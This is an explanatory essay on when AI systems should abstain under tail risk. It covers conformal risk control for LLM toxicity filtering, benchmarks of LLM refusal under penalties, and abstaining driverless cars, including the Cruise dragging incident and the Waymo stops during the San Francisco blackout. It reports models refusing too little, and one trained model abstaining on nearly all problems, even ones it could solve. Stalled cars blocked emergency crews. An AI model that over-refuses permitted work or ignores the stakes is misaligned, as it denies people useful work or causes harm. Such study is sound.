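Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, study toxic replies from a language model. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and an automatic scorer rates each one's toxicity. The model may show only a reply that scores below a cut-off. If none does, it declines to answer, which counts as zero harm. Human ratings define the true harm, but people can't rate every reply as it is generated, so the developer collects their ratings once, for a calibration set of prompts.

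For each prompt in that set and each cut-off, the developer records the worst human rating among the replies that would pass. A higher cut-off lets more replies through, so this rating can only stay the same or rise. At each cut-off, the developer estimates the expected shortfall by averaging these ratings over the worst 1 − β share of prompts, then adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper limit. The developer starts with the lowest cut-off and raises it as long as the upper limit stays within the target.

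Suppose the calibration set has 6,000 prompts, β is 90%, ratings run from 0 to 1, and the target is 0.25. At some cut-off, the ratings of the 600 worst prompts start at 0.10 and average 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The margin at 95% confidence is about 0.013, which puts the upper limit at 0.253, so this cut-off is slightly too loose. With only 600 prompts in the whole set, the margin would be about 0.043, and the cut-off would have to be stricter.

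Chen and colleagues prove that the true shortfall stays within the target with 95% probability over the random choice of calibration prompts. The proof assumes nothing about the language model or the quality of the scorer. A bad scorer gives some toxic replies low scores, so the developer needs a stricter cut-off, which also blocks more harmless replies.

The margin relies on a normal approximation, so the 95% becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large. Chen and colleagues also try two bounds that hold for a set of any size but are more conservative. The simpler one allows for about 1.75% of prompts being worse than the sample suggests, and gives them all the maximum rating of 1. Those prompts make up 17.5% of the worst tenth, so they alone contribute 0.175 to the upper limit. In the example, the limit rises from 0.253 to about 0.40.

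#### The toxicity experiment

The researchers drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for testing toxic output, and had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write 40 replies to each. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. In place of human ratings, they used scores from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier. The scorer was a copy of Detoxify retrained on unrepresentative examples. The experiment therefore tests the statistics, but not how well the method handles real human judgement.

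The experiments used targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and values of β from 50% to 90%. All three versions of the method kept the average shortfall on the test prompts within the target, and the normal approximation came closest to it. Low targets require a lot of filtering. Removing the most toxic 1% of ratings left a shortfall of about 0.81, removing 10% left 0.36, and removing 20% left 0.14.

Chen and colleagues measure how many extra replies caution requires, assuming that the model keeps writing until one passes. If half the replies to a prompt pass, the model needs two attempts on average, and if one in 100 passes, it needs 100. The number of extra replies fell as the scorer's ranking of replies came closer to the "human" one. A model with a fixed number of attempts would decline more often instead.

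Declining counts as zero harm, so a developer could meet any target by having the model decline everything. The guarantee limits harm but, unlike Chow's rule, does not weigh it against the cost c of abstaining. It also uses one cut-off for all prompts, so the model abstains more on high-stakes prompts only if the scorer gives their replies higher scores.

### Control during training and after deployment

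Filtering a finished model's outputs can make the model much less useful. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, therefore include the cut-off in training. They split each batch of training examples in two, calculate the cut-off on one part, and adjust the model to perform well on the other with that cut-off applied. The model can then learn to make predictions that need less filtering. In a test on running a battery that stores and sells electricity, their method earned a higher average profit than setting the cut-off after training, with the same kind of limit on the shortfall of losses.

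Their calibration step replaces the sampling margin with one imaginary extra example with the largest possible loss, B. With 1,000 real examples and β = 95%, the extra example adds about B/50 to the estimated shortfall. That is 0.02 for a rating that can't exceed 1, but 20 for an error whose loss could reach 1,000. The guarantee is exact for any number of examples, but it averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can still give a shortfall above the target.

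The follow-up that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026 drops the calibration set and adjusts the cut-off after every reply. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a running estimate ν of the value at risk. After a loss L, the cut-off changes by

step size × (target − ν − max(L − ν, 0)/(1 − β)).

Their toxicity test used a step size of 0.05, a target of 0.1 and a β of 85%. If ν is 0.05, a harmless reply raises the cut-off by 0.0025 and a reply with a toxicity of 0.8 lowers it by about 0.25, so one bad reply cancels roughly 99 harmless ones. This system becomes stricter after a disaster, unlike the pharmacist who minimised her calendar-year shortfall, who became less careful.

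The paper proves that the shortfall of all losses so far exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of replies, even if an opponent chooses the prompts. The constant is so large that, with the paper's settings, the shortfall is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the target only after about 25,000 replies, or about 1.3 million at β = 95%.

In practice the method did much better. With Llama 3.2-3B, it held the shortfall close to the target whether the mix of replies was stable, grew steadily more toxic or changed erratically. A fixed cut-off from the 2025 method, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, was far too strict. But the online method can react only after harm has occurred, so it is a poor defence against an error that must never happen.

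### What the guarantees assume

The methods with a fixed cut-off assume that new examples are exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that their order carries no information and a new example is as likely to be bad as an old one. A small change to the prompt can break this assumption. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a cut-off for Qwen3-4B, another small open model, to keep its error rate on science questions below 10%. With the original prompt, the model was wrong on 7.3% of the questions it answered. When they asked it to reason step by step and kept the old cut-off, it was wrong on 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

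All the methods so far also assume that losses have an upper limit.

| Method | Data | What it guarantees | Unbounded costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, normal approximation | New prompts like the old ones | Shortfall within target with 95% probability, in large samples | Not in the published proof |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, exact bounds | New prompts like the old ones | The same, in samples of any size | No |
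| Yeh and colleagues, 2025 | New examples like the old ones | Shortfall within target, averaging over calibration sets | No |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Any, including adversarial | Shortfall so far approaches target | No |

Chen and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that a more involved proof could relax the limit on losses. That proof would still need some assumption about the tail, because a sample can easily miss the largest losses, as the pharmacist's 1,000 records often did.

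### How many examples a rare error takes

Suppose a system makes errors independently at a rate ε. The chance that n examples contain no error is (1 − ε)^n, or roughly e^(−nε), which falls to 5% when nε is about 3. So it takes about 3/ε error-free examples to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below ε.

If a phone call costs 1 and a fatal misreading costs 100,000, Chow's threshold is an error probability of 1 in 100,000. Showing that software's error rate is below this threshold takes about 300,000 high-stakes prescriptions read without a mistake, or about 470,000 read with one mistake. A pharmacy that sees ten such prescriptions a year would need 30,000 years to collect 300,000, while a national health service that handles 100 million prescriptions a year, with the same share of high-stakes ones, would need three years.

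Bounding the expected shortfall takes more data than bounding the mean. For a rare error of fixed cost, the expected shortfall at level β is the mean cost divided by 1 − β. Keeping the 95% shortfall of each prescription below 1 therefore requires an error rate 20 times lower than keeping the mean below 1 does, and certifying that rate takes about six million examples.

Requiring this kind of proof does justify abstaining more often on rare high-stakes inputs. If the software's true error rate is one in a million, it would fill every high-stakes prescription under Chow's rule with that figure, but under a rule requiring 95% confidence it would abstain on all of them until it had passed 300,000 tests. The extra abstentions reflect limited evidence about these inputs, and they disappear as evidence accumulates.

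### Separate guarantees for groups of inputs

A guarantee about the average error rate doesn't rule out a high rate in a small group. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single cut-off on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials, and Llama 3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate cut-off for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit in any of 500 trials. By the 3/ε rule, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%.

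The full method sets a cut-off for each group, for broader groups that contain it, and for all inputs together. It uses a higher confidence level for each cut-off so that all of them hold at once. This leads to many more abstentions.

| Model | Answered, one cut-off | Answered, group cut-offs | Error rate, one cut-off | Error rate, group cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
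| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The error rates are far below the 10% that the method allows, so many of these abstentions were unnecessary for meeting the limit.

Every group has the same 10% limit, whatever its errors cost, so rare groups don't automatically get stricter cut-offs. Heart drugs, for example, would have the same limit as skin creams. But a small group does need a wider margin for sampling error. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama on science questions alone, it answered none of them with 25 calibration examples, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Even 25 examples without an error can't establish a 10% limit at 95% confidence.

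In the full method, however, a group with fewer than 30 examples uses a broader group's cut-off instead of its own, so the rarest inputs get the least specific protection. The system can also answer an input that fails its own group's cut-off if the input passes a broader group's. These fallbacks keep the system useful when all errors are about equally serious, but for heart drugs a developer would want to remove them and set a much lower limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and five groups to certify together, the heart-drug group would need about 4,600 examples without an error.

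### Outcomes that abstention hides

Collecting more records doesn't help if they always leave out the dangerous cases. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited data with such gaps can leave the expected shortfall unknown.

In one of his examples, the outcome is known for only a quarter of cases, and half of those outcomes are bad. One predictor always says "good" and another always says "bad", so each is wrong in half of the recorded cases. If every hidden case is good, the first predictor is wrong 12.5% of the time overall and the second 87.5%. Their shortfalls over the worst half of cases are then 0.25 and 1. If every hidden case is bad, the figures swap. The records are identical either way, so no one can tell from them which predictor is safer.

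Narrowing the range requires a limit on how much the hidden cases can differ from the recorded ones. Mansouri assumes that, among cases that look alike, the odds of a bad outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between hidden and recorded cases. Γ = 1 means that both are equally risky. The upper end of the range comes from giving the outcome with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows in every hidden case, then applying Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The lower end comes from using the lowest probability instead. Mansouri proves that every value in between also fits the records, so no better analysis of the same data could narrow the range.

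Suppose someone checked half of the prescription software's readings, 1% of those were wrong, and Γ is 3. The error rate among the unchecked readings is then between 0.34% and 2.9%. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the 95% shortfall is between 0.13 and 0.39. But if the error rate among checked readings were zero, the method would also give zero for the unchecked ones, because three times zero is zero. A limit on odds therefore does not protect against a kind of error that occurs only among unchecked readings.

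Mansouri separated the two sources of uncertainty in simulations with Γ = 2. As the number of records grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the full range, including sampling error, shrank from 0.61 to 0.15, while the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

He also analysed 390,644 loan applications to the American company LendingClub, of which 53,367 led to loans with a known outcome. Among those loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest shortfall of the three he compared. When he estimated the shortfall for all applicants, assuming Γ = 1, the same model had the highest. This estimate is shaky, because nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below the company's minimum and nobody in that group received a loan.

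#### What revealing more outcomes buys

Revealing hidden outcomes reduces the ambiguity, some much more than others. An outcome is worth revealing if its probability is very uncertain and it greatly affects the loss beyond the cut-off. Mansouri multiplies the uncertainty by the effect on the loss, divides by the cost of finding out, and reveals the highest-scoring cases first. He tested this on loans with known outcomes, some of which he hid. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity at a fixed cut-off. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%.

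An abstaining system can often collect such outcomes easily, because the person it defers to supplies the answer, as the mentor did for the learning agent. This doesn't work when abstaining prevents the outcome, as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. Mansouri's results also require losses between 0 and 1, and he leaves unbounded losses to future work.

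### Telling a model what an error costs

All these methods set the cut-off outside the model. A simpler approach is to tell a language model the penalty for an error and let it decide when to abstain. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions and told them the points for right, wrong and refused answers. Refusing always scored 0.

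| Points if right | Points if wrong | Refuse if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 11% |
| 1 | −4 | 20% |
| 4 | −1 | 80% |
| 8 | −1 | 89% |

The models refused far too rarely when errors were heavily penalized. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, their average score with a penalty of 8 was −3.66 without being told the scoring rule and −3.47 when told. Refusing every question would have scored 0. Even when a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. They also refused some questions when a random guess would have gained points on average.

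The models could do the arithmetic, because they refused 93% to 99% of the time when they were offered a pure gamble with the same points, no question to answer, and refusal always the best choice. So Wu and colleagues split the task into separate prompts for answering the question, estimating the chance of being right, and deciding whether to answer. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average GPQA score to −1.31, which was still worse than refusing every question. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with the separate prompts.

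#### Tests on newer models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. At a penalty of 100, a model should refuse if its chance of error is above 1%, but the models barely changed how often they refused. Wang and colleagues then applied the expected-cost rule to each model's stated confidence to decide for the model when to refuse. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 for penalties of 10 or more, on a scale where refusing everything scores 0. All ten models improved but still scored below zero because they were too confident in their wrong answers.

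Some other models do respond to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the required confidence rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Moon's own tests on 12 versions of small open models show how easy it is to mistake a response to wording for a response to stakes. An instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

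More capable models don't necessarily make better decisions about when to refuse. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 questions, half of which call for a refusal, for instance because they lack necessary information. Each question has its own error cost, based on language models' judgements of which mistakes would do the most harm. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it refused only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, while GPT-5 refused 80%, and its overall score was slightly lower than GPT-5's. Letting models reason for longer also led them to answer more questions correctly but attempt more that they should have refused, so their overall scores did not consistently improve.

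Training a model with the penalty can change its behaviour much more than stating the penalty in a prompt. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small model trained on problems that scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. It was right 70% of the time at first, so a penalty of 2.34 would give answering and abstaining the same average score. With a penalty 1.25 times that, it still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy soon rose above the 75% needed for answering to score better than abstaining. With a penalty four times 2.34, it abstained on at least 99%. It had not learned which problems it could safely answer, and abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Chow's rule would probably have had it answer those, since its chance of error on them was low.

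## Driverless cars that stop: when abstaining does the harm

In the language-model tests, declining to answer counted as zero harm, and the pharmacist's call counted as a fixed harm of 1. A driverless car often has no option that safe. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program their cars to stop and request remote help when unsure. But a stopped car blocks part of the road, and moving it is another driving task that can go wrong. In San Francisco, one car dragged a woman along the street while pulling over, and others delayed an ambulance and fire crews by standing still.

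### A car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 18.6 mph. It stopped for a fraction of a second, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise designed its cars to reduce further danger after a collision. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), they would often pull over out of traffic and otherwise stay where they were, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Both responses are abstentions, because the car gives up its journey and leaves the rest to people. But another vehicle may hit a car that stays in a traffic lane, and a car that pulls over may drag someone trapped underneath it.

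Cruise (2024) published an analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stopped there, but a map error ruled that position out. The car reached 7.7 mph and stopped only after the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking.

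The choice between staying and pulling over can follow the same logic as Chow's rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that blocking the lane does 100 units of harm on average and dragging a person does 1 million. If pulling over does no other harm, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. A system that chooses its response based on the most likely point of impact can pull over even when that chance is far above the threshold.

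Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven more than five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem. Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10 million miles.

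Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise had little time to show that the update worked. *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, records that Cruise had ceased business and none of its systems remained on public roads.

### Cars that waited at dark traffic lights

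On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

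In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

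*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, gives a less reassuring account. As early as 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation where the power cut began had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Later, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

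The power cut also made each stop more harmful. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58% more, so a car stopped in the street was more likely to block an ambulance. If Waymo had estimated the harm of a stop from ordinary days, its estimate would have been too low on a day when its cars stopped unusually often.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account that the cars waited for replies as the company had intended. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A surge in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert.

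### Cars that drove into roadworks

Waymo had the opposite problem on 5 November 2026, when three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

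It had done so once before that year. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 earlier incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones. That time, Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars.

Making all cars more cautious would be a poor way to fix both failures. If every car stopped more readily, fewer might enter roadworks, but more would block junctions in a power cut. A lower abstention threshold also would not help a car whose software estimates almost no chance that the road ahead is closed.

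The harm from abstaining also depends on when the car does it. Before the ramp, a car can abstain by taking another route, which adds a few minutes. Once it is on the freeway, abstaining may mean stopping in fast traffic or among construction workers. California's ban makes the cars abstain before the ramp, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.

### When the cost of stopping is random

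Let S be the loss from stopping, which may be a short delay or a blocked ambulance. Expected cost then favours stopping when

p × E[C] > E[S], or equivalently p > E[S] / E[C].

Both averages should describe the situation the car is in, such as a power cut, and not a typical day.

A heavy tail in S raises the threshold, and a heavy tail in C lowers it. Suppose a stop costs at least 1 and an error at least 10, and both costs have power-law tails with an exponent of 1.1. The mean costs are then 11 and 110, so the threshold is 10%. It was 0.91% when abstaining had a fixed cost of 1. If S alone has an infinite mean, the car should never stop.

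When a cost is heavy-tailed, the average in past records is usually lower than the true mean. Underestimating S, the cost of stopping, in this way makes the cars stop too readily. Outsiders can't check whether this happens with Waymo, because the city has no access to the company's detailed data on how long its cars stopped and where.

When the stopping cost is random, minimising the expected shortfall of a single decision also need not lead to either Chow's rule or abstaining on everything, because that earlier result assumed a fixed c. The invented example below compares crossing a dark junction with stopping at it.

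| | Crossing | Stopping, if its cost is fixed | Stopping, with its own rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss in 1 case in 1,000 | 800 | 1 | 5,000 |
| **Mean loss** | **0.8** | **1** | **6** |
| **95% expected shortfall** | **16** | **1** | **101** |

With the rare disaster included, stopping has a higher mean and a tail six times as bad. A designer who looks only at the tail of driving errors would leave out the losses from stopping, compare the first two columns, and choose to stop because 1 is far below 16. Expected shortfall gives a sensible answer if the designer applies it to each option's whole distribution. A lexicographic rule would need the same information, since it has to find the least dangerous option when every option is risky.

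If stopping led to the loss of 5,000 only once in 10,000 cases, its expected shortfall would be 11, and a designer minimising expected shortfall should choose to stop. If stopping led to that loss more often than about once in 6,700 cases, crossing would have the lower shortfall. The choice therefore depends on a small probability. To estimate it, a company would need data from thousands of stops and would have to find out what happened to the people stuck behind each one.

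### When a whole fleet stops

The company must also allow for how many other cars are stopping. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has 1,000 cars in a city and remote staff who can answer 2,400 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour and the staff cope easily. In a power cut, each car sends six an hour, or 6,000 in total, and the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour.

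If waiting cars send no further requests, the backlog grows more slowly and levels off at 600 cars, because the other 400 send 2,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. Most of this backlog builds up within half an hour. At that level, 60% of the fleet is stopped at junctions, and each reply takes an average of 15 minutes.

The real figures are only partly public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request took one person 105 seconds, the staff could answer 2,400 an hour. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies, including Waymo, disclosed how often its remote staff step in.

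Suppose that a car blocking a junction costs 1 a minute, a crash costs 1 million, and a reply from staff removes the risk of a crash. Crossing without a reply has a 1 in 1 million chance of a crash, so its expected cost is 1. On an ordinary day, a reply takes 15 seconds and waiting for it costs 0.25, so the car should ask. In the backlog, waiting costs 15, so the car should cross. The abstention threshold rises from a crash risk of 1 in 4 million to about 1 in 67,000, although the risk at the junction is unchanged.

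If each car decides whether to ask based on the current wait, the cars could still all make the wrong choice at once. If all of them stopped asking, the queue would clear and asking would become the better choice again. The company therefore has to set the threshold for the fleet as a whole.

| Policy during the power cut | Requests an hour | Cost of waiting, per hour | Expected cost of crashes, per hour |
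|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at every dark junction | 2,400, limited by the staff | 36,000 | 0 |
| Ask at one junction in three | 2,000 | about 500 | 4,000 |

Asking everywhere eliminates crashes in this example but makes the total loss eight times as large. If some junctions are more dangerous than others, the cars should ask at those. Similarly, if the doctor can take only ten calls a day, the pharmacist should save them for the riskiest prescriptions.

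Chow's rule is applied to each input separately, which doesn't work here because each car's request for help makes other cars wait longer. Stopped cars can also do more harm together than they would separately, since an ambulance can usually drive around one but may not get around twenty.

SFMTA asks the regulator to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet. Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet would not be enough. If the invented company doubled both its cars and its staff, each reply would still take 15 minutes in a power cut, but 1,200 cars instead of 600 would be waiting in the same streets.

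Shutting down the service doesn't clear the streets immediately either. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new state rules that let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. Such an order works only if the cars can leave without help or someone answers when they can't. During the power cut, the city told companies twice to keep their cars away from the burning building. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo, trying to get a car moved out of the fire crew's way.
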